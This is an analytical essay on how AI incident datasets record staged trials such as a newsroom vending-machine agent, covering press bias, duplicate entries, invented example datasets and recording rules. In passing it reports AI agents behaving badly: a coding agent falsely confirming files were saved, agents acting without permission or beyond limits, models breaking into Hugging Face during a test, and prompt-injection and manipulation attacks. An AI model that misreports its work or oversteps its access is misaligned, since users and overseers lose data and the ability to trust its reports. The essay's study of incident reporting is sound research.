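A psychologist studying whether software maintainers give in to pressure from fake colleagues would normally need approval from an ethics committee, and probably the maintainers' consent. AISI did not set out to study this, but the maintainer was in much the same position as an unwitting subject. In terms of Feinberg's distinction between setbacks and wrongs, the maintainer was arguably wronged despite losing little more than some time, unlike the people running the vending machine, who suffered a setback but were not wronged.

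A dataset that records only losses would leave this out. The OECD's definition could cover it, because it includes violations of human rights and of certain legal obligations, but an editor would have to identify which right or law was violated. Being lied to by a stranger online doesn't necessarily violate either.

The malicious code is easier to classify. It closely fits the AI Incident Database's definition of near harm, because it was on its way into software the public uses and a person outside the AI system stopped it. The event should be one record rather than nineteen, because AISI found that most of the actions were part of a single connected line of activity by one agent.

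### How much cost is enough?

One objection to counting harm to outsiders is that almost every live trial inconveniences someone outside it. A seller had to take back the newsroom's PlayStation, and someone had to deliver eggs that Geoffrey Fowler had never ordered. If this much inconvenience is enough, almost every trial outside a laboratory is an incident, and the criterion no longer distinguishes incidents from other trials.

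A minimum financial loss would be simple to apply, but it would work badly. Hugging Face has not said how much the intrusion cost, and a false witness statement has no price. A $1,000 minimum, for example, could exclude both while including a broken shop window.

It makes more sense to judge effects on people outside a test by the threshold that already applies to unplanned events. The AI Incident Database's threshold is a consequence worse than ordinary inconvenience, and an editor can ask whether the same consequence would justify a record if a customer's agent had caused it in everyday use. A returned console would not, because shops handle returns all the time. Nor would the egg delivery, since people are paid to deliver groceries. A break-in would qualify regardless of who caused it.

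The threshold also excludes some cases in which outsiders were put at risk but are not known to have lost anything, such as when Replit's agent deleted a database that listed executives.

Small burdens that add up are harder to judge. Suppose that an agent in a trial sends a pointless email to 10,000 strangers, and each spends a minute on it. Together they lose about 167 hours, but each suffers only a nuisance. If one charity's help desk had to do 167 hours of extra work, most editors would see harm. It seems reasonable to add up the burdens on one person or organisation, as with the wiki's moderators, but not to create an incident by adding together thousands of trivial ones. The drawback of this rule is that an organiser could bother a great many people without the trial ever counting as an incident. An editor who thinks such a trial points to a larger danger can still file it as an issue.

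## Why entertaining failures are recorded more often than dull ones

A failure can meet every definition of an AI incident and still never enter a dataset because nobody wrote about it. Both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor depend mainly on news, and journalists look for stories that people will enjoy or find shocking. A shop agent that gives away a PlayStation makes a better story than a coding agent that loses some files. Staged events are also easier for journalists to cover than accidents, because the organiser can invite them before anything has gone wrong.

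### From event to record

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) gives an example of a dull failure. A coding agent told its user that it had saved some files to disk when it had not. The user asked it twice to check, both times it confirmed that the files were saved, and the data was lost. The researchers found the case among posts on X. The table follows this failure and the newsroom vending machine through the six filters between an event and a record.

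| Filter | The lost files | The vending machine |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the failure | The user had to discover that the files were missing | A reporter stocked the shelves and watched for trouble |
| Someone blames the AI | The user could have suspected a mistake of their own | Everyone knew that an AI agent set the prices |
| Evidence survives | One conversation, which is easy to delete | Messages in a chat with nearly 70 journalists |
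| Someone reports it | An employer's confidentiality rules could have prevented this | The party that hosted the trial was a newspaper |
| A dataset picks it up | A single post on X is easy to miss | A major newspaper published it and other sites repeated it |
| It fits the definitions | Lost data can count as harm | Lost money can count as harm |

The fourth filter probably keeps many serious failures from being recorded. A person hurt by a chatbot may not want publicity, and lawyers may advise a company to keep quiet after its agent exposes customers' data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also point out that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing their conversations with AI systems. In the newsroom, nobody had much reason to stay silent, because Anthropic wanted people to find weaknesses and the Journal wanted an article.

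A good ending helps a story pass the fifth filter. The Wall Street Journal opened its article with a mock résumé for the agent, listing "total disregard for profit margins" among its skills. Four days later, FlowingData quoted the passage about all the prices dropping to zero and called it "fun to see where things are at now". The post had no new reporting, but it brought the story to more people who might submit it to a dataset.

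Mengesha and colleagues argue that the biases at each filter multiply. Small advantages can therefore compound into a very large one. Suppose an entertaining event has an 89% chance of passing each of the six filters, and a dull one has a 35% chance. About half of the entertaining events would become records, but only about 0.2% of the dull ones.

Mengesha and colleagues also judge that an event is most likely to be recorded if it is sudden, dramatic and new, clearly involves AI, and harms individuals who speak English, have resources and are willing to talk. The vending machine fits this description almost perfectly, since the people it harmed were professional writers. The events least likely to be recorded are slow and spread across many people, especially people who are poor or live far from the international press. The researchers based these categories on their own judgement and did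 not measure any probabilities.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect news coverage to favour incidents that are novel, emotional, centred on a person or seriously harmful, such as a death. An amusing trial can attract coverage through novelty and human interest alone. Without them, a loss of a few hundred dollars would rarely reach a national newspaper.

### How the OECD's monitor turns news into entries

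The OECD's monitor is a good place to see how press attention affects a dataset, because the OECD has published the steps:

1. Event Registry, the news service that supplies the data, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. It passes on the events tagged with AI-related concepts, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
2. The monitor analyses about 1,000 of these events a day. A small language model removes those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger one classifies the rest.
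3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label among them becomes the label of the event.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles. The system chooses them from different outlets, according to each outlet's ranking in its own country.
5. The system compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a model decides whether any of them describe the same event.

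The bias enters with the articles, since none of these steps selects for humour. An event without any coverage can't be among the 1,000. The vote in the third step then gives each article equal weight, whether or not it contains original reporting. If one newspaper describes a trial as a disaster and nine websites rewrite its article, that description may get ten votes.

The ranking in the fourth step favours well-known outlets, which probably improves accuracy because they tend to have more fact checkers. But an event staged in a famous newsroom already has an article that the system is likely to use, while a local paper's report on a faulty benefits system may rank below brief coverage from larger outlets.

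The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and according to the OECD, later articles are likely to become a separate event. This works well for a story that news outlets all cover in the same week. A harm that emerges over two years through a lawsuit, an audit and a regulator's decision may be recorded as several entries, or not at all if no single report attracts attention. Popular stories can also reappear, for instance in lists of the year's worst AI failures.

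Repeated coverage can inflate the number of entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 full matches, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

The OECD's methodology page puts the number of incidents and hazards the monitor adds each day at around 10 in one place and at an average of 30 in another. The growth of the collection suggests that 30 is closer. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in the first half of 2026, and the OECD listed about 18,579 in late October. If the first count dates from between mid-April and the end of June, the monitor grew by roughly 20 to 35 entries a day, but some of these may be older events because the OECD has also been reprocessing its archive. Between 1% and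 3% of the AI events analysed become entries, depending on which daily figure is right.

A staged event can become an entry even when nothing goes wrong. On 22 October 2026, the monitor listed a demonstration in which the Chinese company Unitree's new humanoid robot disarmed attackers, lifted cars and performed martial arts. According to the machine-written explanation, no harm occurred, but the event counts as a hazard because such a robot could plausibly injure somebody. That may be a fair reading of the definition, but an equally dangerous, less impressive robot would probably have attracted fewer articles and might never have reached the classifier.

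The OECD's listing page calls the monitor an "automated media discourse monitor". The description is accurate, because the monitor measures what the press reports about AI, and what AI does only to the extent that the press covers it.

### Who chooses stories for the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database depends on a fairly small group of contributors. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named people made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, an average of 40 each, and anonymous contributors made the rest. One of these contributors usually has to notice a failure before it is recorded, and an amusing article that spreads widely is more likely to reach them than a technical notice.

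A few enthusiastic contributors can also affect how prominent an incident appears. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) explains that the number of reports attached to an incident was meant to indicate public interest. In practice, one person often submits many reports about the same event. The count can also understate coverage. The AI Incident Database has only one report for the newsroom vending machine, although other outlets also covered the trial.

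In their guide, the database's editors Atherton and McGregor warn that it probably gives too much space to spectacular events, stories reported in English, rich countries and well-known companies. They expect it to miss more of the harm that affects marginalised groups, happens inside private organisations or looks like ordinary administration. They advise editors to search local outlets, regulators' publications, technical notices and sources in other languages when they can, but an editor with a queue of submissions may not have much time for this.

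### How a few events can supply a third of the records

A simple formula shows how much these differences matter. The staged share of a dataset's records is:

**pS·nS / (pS·nS + pU·nU)**

- nS is the number of staged events that happened.
- nU is the number of unplanned events that happened.
- pS is the probability that a staged event becomes a record.
- pU is the probability that an unplanned event becomes a record.

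The top of the fraction is the expected number of staged records, and the bottom is the expected number of all records.

In a hypothetical year, 10,000 events qualify as incidents, of which 20 are staged and 9,980 are unplanned. If a staged event has a 0.5 probability of being recorded and an unplanned event has a 0.002 probability, the dataset would contain about 10 staged events (0.5 × 20) and about 20 unplanned ones (0.002 × 9,980). Staged events would make up 0.2% of the events but about a third of the records.

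The staged share of records depends on how much more likely a staged event is to be recorded than an unplanned one, which is 250 times in this example. If it were 25 times, either because fewer staged events were recorded or because more unplanned ones were, the staged share would fall to about 5%. If both kinds were equally likely to be recorded, the share would be 0.2%, the same as among all events.

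Duplicate entries make the imbalance worse. If each recorded staged event produced two entries, perhaps because the press covered it again a month later, the dataset would have 20 staged entries and 20 unplanned ones, so half of its entries would come from 0.2% of the events.

Nobody knows the real values, but one small sample happens to give the same share as the invented example. Of the twelve entries on chatbots and self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database, three were safety tests, six were individual cases and three were composites. Tests therefore make up a third of the entries that were not composites.

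A very low value for pU is at least plausible. There are six individual cases on record, against the researchers' estimate of about 4 million bad conversations in the United States that year. Most of those conversations presumably did not lead to an injury, so not all of them would count as incidents. But if even one in a thousand did, there would have been about 4,000 incidents, and six records would be 0.15% of them.

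The value of pS depends heavily on what counts as a staged event. A probability of 0.5 might suit trials that a newspaper hosts and writes about. But AI developers also run many tests internally, most of which never become public, and if nS included all of them, pS would be tiny. The formula is therefore most useful for a specific kind of staged event, such as live trials with a journalist present.

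### What studies of coverage have found

Companies could in principle make up for gaps in the news by disclosing failures themselves. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, checked whether companies do this in reports to American investors. They merged records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents, then compared them with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event. The companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents.

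The filings also mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. The researchers attribute this difference to companies disclosing risks that could cost their investors money. Companies may report failures elsewhere, such as on their blogs, so the study does not show that they hide the other 98% of harms to society. But the filings don't fill the gaps that journalists leave.

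Anthropic seems to have been unusually open about its vending machine. It voluntarily published the results from its office and then invited a newspaper to repeat the experiment. It is much easier for a company to be open about a test that lost a few hundred dollars than about a product that harmed its customers.

Harm to children is especially hard to see in the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 child-related incidents from the same three collections, acknowledges that the collections favour sudden, alarming events with legal consequences. Emotional dependence on a chatbot develops gradually and rarely produces an event a journalist could report. Every incident also came through an adult or an institution, such as a journalist, a regulator or someone bringing a lawsuit, and none included a child's own account. By contrast, a reporter who poses as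 a fourteen-year-old can publish the whole conversation the next day.

Famous companies appear often as well. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted the deployers in the AI Incident Database and found 39 incidents for Tesla and 36 for Facebook, or about 6% each. The study raises the possibility of bias among the people who submit and review incidents. The count alone can't establish this, because both companies have so many users that they might simply cause more incidents. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on how much people use each company's products.

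None of these studies measured how amusing the failures were. They provide good evidence that the datasets have large gaps, and reasonable grounds for thinking that drama, fame and legal visibility help an event get recorded. That funny failures also have an advantage is an inference from how news works. Researchers could test this directly by taking failures that a company had logged internally, asking readers to rate how entertaining each one was, and checking which later appeared in the press and the datasets.

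### Collecting failures from social media

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to avoid relying on journalists by collecting incidents from X. They looked for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the system's users or developers. They also included related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. Between October 2025 and March 2026, they collected posts that mentioned both AI and a problem and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation.

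| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first check by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts with credible evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The researchers screened for staged and fabricated events in the third step. A stronger language model read each post, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. They instructed it to filter out jokes, memes, scams and promotional material, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. A post needed a score of at least 5 to count. The model also had to identify experiments and tests, which the researchers excluded even when the behaviour was real.

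The newsroom vending machine would probably have failed this last check. Other cases of manipulation passed, including one in which somebody persuaded an agent managing a cryptocurrency fund to transfer tokens. The agent transferred about $270,000 worth, far more than the person had asked for. The weakness resembles the one the journalists exploited, but the loss was hundreds of times larger.

The screening has limits. The researchers tested the scoring model on 52 posts, and it agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the sample was small, and the test covered the scores for scheming, not the classification of experiments, which the researchers describe as "imperfect". Screenshots are also easy to fake. A link to a shared conversation is much harder to alter, but it doesn't show whether the user set up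 the conversation as a joke.

The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents the researchers found, which supports the view that news misses many technical failures. But social media has a similar bias. The researchers acknowledge that people are more likely to post about dramatic behaviour, and that users of X include many technology professionals. The collection includes the agent that lost its user's files but presumably leaves out many duller failures.

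### One experiment in several collections

Anthropic's vending experiment, Project Vend, also appears outside AI datasets. Museum of Failure's *Anthropic Project Vend* is an exhibit about the earlier trial in the company's office. It covers the tungsten cubes the agent sold at a loss and an episode in which the agent insisted it was a man wearing a blue blazer. The exhibit calls the project a "hilarious yet vital case study" but gives no figure for the money lost.

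Catalogue of Catastrophe, a list of failed and troubled projects from around the world, includes the newsroom trial. *Are AI agents ready to play?*, its entry on the trial, reports that the agent was about $1,000 in debt after three weeks and lists the project's cost as not available. It also credits Anthropic with achieving an important research objective and praises the company for sharing the story. The project is therefore listed partly because a successful test exposed the agent's weaknesses.

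With the AI Incident Database's record and two entries in the OECD's monitor, this makes at least five entries in four collections for two small trials. The OECD entry from December 2025 refers to vending machines in "offices and newsrooms", so it overlaps with the monitor's separate entry for the office trial. A museum is entitled to choose its exhibits for entertainment, but someone who comes across the experiment in several places could easily take the repetition as evidence that such losses are common.

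### The bias that would remain without staged events

Excluding staged events would leave most of the press bias in place. In the invented example, an editor who removed the 10 staged records would still have 20 unplanned ones that journalists had selected.

Suppose that 80 of the 9,980 unplanned events were dramatic and each had a 15% chance of being recorded, while the other 9,900 were dull and each had a 0.08% chance. The dataset would contain about 12 dramatic events and 8 dull ones. Even with all staged events removed, 0.8% of the unplanned events would supply 60% of the records, so removing staged events is not enough to make a dataset representative.

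The reply is weaker as an argument that staged events need no special treatment. A car crash would have happened whether or not a reporter covered it, but when a newspaper hosts a trial, its interest in the story helps cause the event. Press attention can therefore raise both the number of staged events (nS) and the chance that each is recorded (pS), whereas for accidents it mainly affects the chance of a record.

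Staged events are also easier to identify. An editor can usually find out whether somebody arranged a run, but there is no clear point at which an accident becomes too dramatic. Editors have little reason to ignore a distortion they can see just because they can't remove all the others.

Reducing the rest of the bias requires more sources. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. For harms that are too private or widespread to appear as separate news stories, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. If better sources raised the probability of recording a dull failure from 0.0008 to 0.01, the example would gain about 91 records. The share of staged records would then fall from a third to about 8%, without an editor removing any.

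## How including staged events changes the counts, trends and causes

Whether staged events distort a dataset depends on what the dataset is used to study. A staged test can reveal a new danger, but counting a dozen of them can make a rare cause of failure look like the main one. An invented dataset of 40 AI agent failures shows how large these effects can be.

### Forty invented records

The invented dataset covers two years. Staged events make up 12 of its 40 records, because the press covers them so readily.

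| | Staged | Unplanned | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Year two | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Both years | 12 | 28 | 40 |

With the staged events, the yearly count triples from 10 to 30. Without them, it grows 2.5 times, from 8 to 20. The causes change much more:

| Cause | Staged | Unplanned | Share of all 40 | Share of the 28 unplanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users talked the system into it | 9 | 4 | 32.5% | 14.3% |
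| The agent acted on the wrong file, account or person | 1 | 10 | 27.5% | 35.7% |
| The agent acted without permission | 1 | 8 | 22.5% | 28.6% |
| Other | 1 | 6 | 17.5% | 21.4% |

A policymaker who saw all 40 records would probably conclude that failures had tripled and that manipulation by users was the leading cause. They might then fund work on making agents harder to persuade, although agents that delete the wrong file harm ordinary users more often. Part of the tripling comes from testing, since staged records rose fivefold.

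The same policymaker could also underestimate manipulation by looking only at the 28 unplanned records, where it caused just one failure in seven. It may be rare there because few people have tried it yet, or because successful fraudsters keep quiet. The nine tests are good evidence that people can manipulate agents, and a policymaker who never saw them might ignore a weakness that criminals will later use. Growth of 2.5 times also does not show that agents became more dangerous. If people used agents five times as much in year two, failures per use halved.

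With so few records, the difference between the two growth figures could easily be due to chance. If the counts vary as independent accidents do, a rise from 8 to 20 is compatible with true growth of about 1.1 to 5.7 times, and a rise from 10 to 30 with about 1.5 to 6.1 times. Persuasion is the cause in 75% of the staged records and 14% of the unplanned ones, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

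### Discovering new hazards

Staged events are most useful for finding dangers that nobody has recorded before. Suppose that both staged records from year one involved persuasion, and that all four unplanned cases of persuasion came in year two. Readers would then have had up to a year's warning. If an editor had left the staged records out, the first record of the problem would have been of someone being harmed. The number of tests matters much less, because a ninth successful attempt to talk an agent into something adds little information unless it uses a new method or a different kind of agent.

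Tests mostly reveal the hazards that testers think to look for. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares its catalogue of 487 public reports about AI agents with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases. In every InjecAgent case, an attacker has planted instructions in material that the agent reads. The catalogue includes 92 failures that InjecAgent would miss because they involved no attacker, such as agents running destructive commands, and 87 of these did real harm.

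People can also turn a warning from a test into a report of harm when they repeat it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) opens with a list of "high-profile cases of harm". The list includes a $25.6 million scam and explicit deepfakes, but also the finding that AI systems have "been demonstrated to be capable of blackmail and deception". That finding has no victim, so it belongs in a list of hazards.

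### Ranking causes

Staged events mislead most when an analyst ranks causes, because testers choose how to attack. If testers set out to persuade an agent to give away its money and succeed, they chose the cause of the failure before the trial began.

The distortion is larger in a real catalogue than in the invented one. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 199 AI agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The most common cause, at 41% of the records, was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. But most of those records were attacks that researchers had carried out on real products to show that they were possible. Prompt injection caused 76 of the catalogue's 89 test attacks and only 2 of its 72 incidents with real-world harm.

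A company that saw only the 41% figure might spend most of its security budget on prompt injection. In the records of real harm, the most common causes were an agent acting on the wrong target (23 cases) and an agent using authority that should have required a confirmation or a limit (21 cases). Persuasion in conversation, the main cause in the invented tests, accounted for only one of the 199 incidents.

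Prompt injection may be more dangerous than the two cases of real harm suggest. Victims may not notice a well-hidden attack, and companies may have fixed some weaknesses after researchers reported them and before criminals could use them. If such fixes happened, the tests are part of the reason there was so little harm, and an analyst who discarded them would lose the evidence for this explanation.

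Mixing tests with other events also distorts comparisons between kinds of agent. Kumar and colleagues judged that a generative AI system had itself taken the action in 336 of their records. Real harm occurred in 8% of these records for assistants, which act only within a user's request, and in 54% for fully autonomous agents. This gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant records were researchers' test attacks or reports of security weaknesses, which rarely involve a victim. When such records are excluded for both kinds of agent, the gap almost disappears, with harm in 6 of 7 records for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents.

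Seven records are too few to show that the two kinds of agent are equally safe, and events with no harm are less likely to be reported. But the comparison does show that the original gap came largely from the mix of records. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, but this conclusion does little to help sell those products.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker does not let users filter incidents by whether they were tests. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. Users can filter the yearly numbers by the type of risk, the entity that caused it, its timing, the severity of the harm and the purpose of the AI.

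The timing filter, which separates risks before deployment from risks after it, would not catch live trials. The AI Incident Database shows the newsroom vending machine with the MIT label "Post-deployment" and lists the cause as "Lack of capability or robustness". MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that this cause label covers the overwhelming majority of incidents in its category for system failures. An agent that dozens of journalists tried to fool is therefore grouped with agents that failed during ordinary work. The broad label does at least keep tests from pushing persuasion to the top of a ranking, since persuasion has no label of its own there.

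Researchers can also recognise the problem and still use a staged event as an example. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. They argue that staged failures show what a system might do "rather than which breakdowns recur in use". They excluded research findings with no deployed system and cases with no actual failure or harm, but neither rule excludes a live trial that loses money.

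The researchers use the newsroom vending machine as their example of an autonomous agent that gradually drifts from its goal. "Drift" is a doubtful description of an agent that gave in to forged board minutes and invented company rules. The trial is only one of 13 cases of drift by highly autonomous agents, so it hardly affects the count, and the researchers warn that their counts do not measure how common each breakdown is. But the example could still mislead a designer, who might limit how much an agent remembers when it needs a way to check who is giving it orders.

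### Tracking trends

Including staged events changes a growth figure only if their share of the records changes. In the invented dataset, that share rose from 20% in year one to 33% in year two, which exaggerated the growth. If year two had contained 5 staged events instead of 10, the total would have risen from 10 to 25, and growth would have been by a factor of 2.5 with or without the staged events.

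Including staged events can also have the opposite effect and make the growth in other failures look smaller than it was, as happened in the catalogue of 199 agent incidents. The total rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026, or about 2.2 times. Incidents with an attacker, most of them researchers' tests, rose only from 50 to 59, while incidents without one rose from 13 to 77, almost sixfold.

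Even the sixfold rise includes some staged events. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 62 caused harm in real use, one was a researcher's test, and the other 27 apparently came from AI companies' own evaluations, which are also staged. If the companies published most of these 27 in 2026, part of the increase reflects more testing or more openness about it.

In a smaller example, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots and self-harm. They found 2 entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. If only individual cases are counted, the increase is threefold, from 2 to 6. Adding the three safety tests brings the 2025 count to 9, which is 4.5 times the 2024 count.

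Their conclusion did not depend on these counts, which they used only to set a minimum for the amount of harm. Tests should not count towards such a minimum, because a tester who pretends to be suicidal is not in danger. Including three tests made almost no difference here, but it could matter for a harm with few recorded victims.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative states that AI incidents are "on the rise" and displays the number for each year. Without a filter for tests, readers cannot tell how much of the rise is due to tests. The initiative advises readers to treat trends as indicative because reporting is voluntary and the sample is biased. Simon Mylius, who developed the classification tool, told TIME that the AI Incident Database groups very different technologies together, such as self-driving cars and chatbots, which makes trends hard to see. Grouping tests with accidents obscures trends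 in a similar way.

### Estimating rates

The best argument for keeping staged events is that they can be used to calculate a rate, which ordinary incident counts cannot. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, and that measure is usually missing. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, for example, nobody could say how many other companies had given an agent the same access without losing anything.

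The organiser of a trial usually knows when it started and ended, how many people took part and how much money the agent could spend. The organiser can also keep complete logs and is normally willing to answer questions, whereas a company may provide neither logs nor answers after an accident.

The calculation is simple:

**failures per week of trial = number of failures / number of weeks**

In the three-week newsroom trial, journalists got the agent to make its goods free three times, an average of one failure a week. With only three events, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 2.9 a week. The average also combines results from two versions of the agent.

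The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The AI Incident Database treats the entire trial as one incident, which would give a rate of one failure every three weeks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved when a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. An organiser can avoid the problem by defining a failure before the trial starts.

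Calculating a rate from several trials in an incident dataset is riskier, because the dataset contains only the trials in which something went wrong. Suppose each of the 12 staged events in the invented dataset lasted three weeks and had one failure. Dividing 12 failures by 36 weeks gives 0.33 a week. If another 28 three-week trials went smoothly and nobody recorded them, the correct rate is 12 failures in 120 weeks, or 0.1 a week, which is less than a third of the rate calculated from the incident records alone.

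To estimate a failure rate, an analyst needs a list of all the trials, including those without failures. By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, if nothing fails in 30 weeks, an analyst can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/30, or 0.1 failures a week. Incident datasets leave out this result because no incident occurred.

Even a well-measured rate from a trial may not apply to ordinary use, because people trying to break a system behave differently from people buying a snack. If an ordinary office had only one person as determined as the newsroom's 70 or so journalists, and failures were proportional to the number of such people, the rate would fall from one failure a week to one every 70 weeks, or about 16 months.

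Both of those assumptions are guesses. A thief who hopes to make money might try harder than 70 journalists who already have their story, and an online shop with a million customers would probably attract several thieves. Testers' enthusiasm can also fade, as it did in Anthropic's offices.

A trial rate is best used to compare agents under the same conditions. If the same testers fool one agent ten times in a month and another once, the second is probably more resistant to that group's methods. The rate does not predict how often either agent would fail in a normal shop.

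Trials in which nobody tries to cause a failure, such as Geoffrey Fowler's search for cheap eggs, should predict ordinary use better than trials meant to cause one. One purchase gives almost no information about how often an agent buys something without permission, but if a reviewer made the same kind of request 500 times and it happened 10 times, 2% would be a reasonable first estimate for similar requests.

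### Pricing insurance

Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident data. Insurers need to know how often a loss happens and how large it is on average, and staged events can affect both. Suppose the staged events in the invented dataset cost $500 each on average, because their organisers set small budgets, and the unplanned ones cost $20,000.

| | Records | Average loss | Total loss |
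|---|---|---|---|
| With staged events | 40 | $14,150 | $566,000 |
| Without staged events | 28 | $20,000 | $560,000 |

The total loss hardly changes, because the extra records and the lower average almost cancel out. But an insurer could get the total wrong if it took the count and the average loss from different sources. If it multiplied the count of 40 by an average loss of $20,000 from its own claims, it would expect losses of $800,000, which is 43% too high. The insurer couldn't set a price from either version alone, because it would also need to know how many agents were in use.

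Trials can still help an insurer judge a particular customer. If a company wants cover for an agent that buys supplies, the insurer could ask for a trial to see whether the agent's spending limit holds. Trials that harm outsiders also belong in the loss data. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, other companies that run such tests might want insurance against causing a similar break-in.

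### Assigning responsibility

Counting staged events makes careful companies look worse. Suppose that one company in the invented dataset had 8 staged and 4 unplanned failures, while a competitor had 10 unplanned failures and never invited anyone to test its agent. With staged events included, the first company has 12 failures and the second has 10. Without them, the first has 4 and the second still has 10. Kumar and colleagues see a similar effect in their catalogue, where companies with well-developed programmes for disclosing weaknesses become more visible. California's exception for evaluations helps to avoid this problem.

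Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often need opposite designs. A company is less likely to voluntarily report a failure to an agency that might fine it. A public ranking of companies by number of incidents could also discourage reporting, even without a fine.

If a staged test harms outsiders, it should count against the organiser as much as an ordinary accident would, because the organiser chose to run the test and could have contained it better. Arguably it should count more, since the organiser expected the system to misbehave.

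### Finding staged events in existing data

The AI Incident Database has no field for staged events, but an analyst who downloads it can look for them by searching for records that list the same party as deployer and harmed party. This works because the organiser of a trial often bears its losses. Atherton and McGregor explain that both fields draw on a single registry of names, so a program can compare entries without correcting for different spellings. The analyst should note the download date, because editors sometimes merge names or change old records, which can alter the results.

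The search should accept partial matches. The record of the newsroom vending machine matches exactly, but the record of Bard's mistake also lists Google's shareholders as harmed parties, so a search for identical lists would miss it.

The search will also pick up many unplanned events. If a company's agent deletes company files during normal work, the company is both deployer and harmed party, although nobody arranged a test. Broad labels can also create false matches, because editors often add a general class to a specific name. If a class such as "AI coding assistant users" appears in both fields, it may refer to different people in each.

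The search will miss other staged events because someone other than the tester bore the harm. Anthropic ran the test in which Claude sent a false tip about a murder, but the party at risk was the Philadelphia police. When a reporter poses as a teenager to test a company's chatbot, an editor may list the company as the deployer and children as the harmed party. Searching titles and articles for words such as "test", "trial", "experiment" and "evaluation" would find some of these events.

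The matches are therefore only candidates, and somebody has to read the articles. Suppose the search flagged 15 of the 40 invented records, 9 of them staged and 6 unplanned. An analyst who deleted all 15 without reading them would remove the 6 unplanned events and leave in 3 staged ones that the search missed.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged records would show roughly how many staged events the search had missed. Wang and colleagues checked their search for human-agent breakdowns this way. They read 280 of the 2,775 records the search had not selected and found that 23, or 8.2%, belonged in the study. If the sample was typical, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, compared with the 695 in the study.

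## Choosing a recording rule: exclude, separate, label or include

Finding staged events in an existing dataset takes a lot of reading because nobody marked them as staged when entering the records. Editors can avoid this problem by adopting a recording rule, a policy on whether and how to enter such events. They could exclude staged events, keep them in a separate collection, include them with a label, or include them without one. People in aviation, medicine and computer security have faced similar choices for much longer than editors of AI datasets have.

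### Exclusion: test flights and a crash staged for YouTube

Aviation defines accidents strictly, but its definition does not exclude all staged events. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, defines an accident in Annex 13, its rules for accident investigation. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's accident investigators (BAAI), reproduces the definition. Someone must suffer a fatal or serious injury, or the aircraft must sustain certain kinds of damage. The definition leaves out injuries that people inflict on themselves or others, but it has no such exception for damage and no exception for test flights.

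Read literally, the ICAO definition of an accident includes a pilot wrecking a plane on purpose. But Flight Safety Foundation's *Sabotage/Intentional Acts* says that intentional acts fall outside the definition and that safety statistics do not always include them.

The American definition is broader. Under eCFR's *§ 830.2 Definitions*, an accident is any death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft from when people board for a flight until they have left the plane. The rule has no exception for tests or deliberate acts. However, a drone crash that doesn't seriously hurt anyone is an accident only if the drone had an airworthiness certificate and sustained substantial damage. If a company crashes an uncertified prototype drone and destroys only the drone, the crash is therefore not an accident, but it is one if it breaks a bystander's leg.

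The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had to apply these rules to a plane crash staged in 2021. Trevor Jacob, a pilot, had a sponsorship deal to promote a wallet in a YouTube video. According to the US Attorney's Office's *Santa Barbara County Man Sentenced to 6 Months in Prison*, he fixed cameras to his plane, put on a parachute and took off from Lompoc, California, on 24 November. About 35 minutes later he jumped out and filmed himself and the plane coming down.

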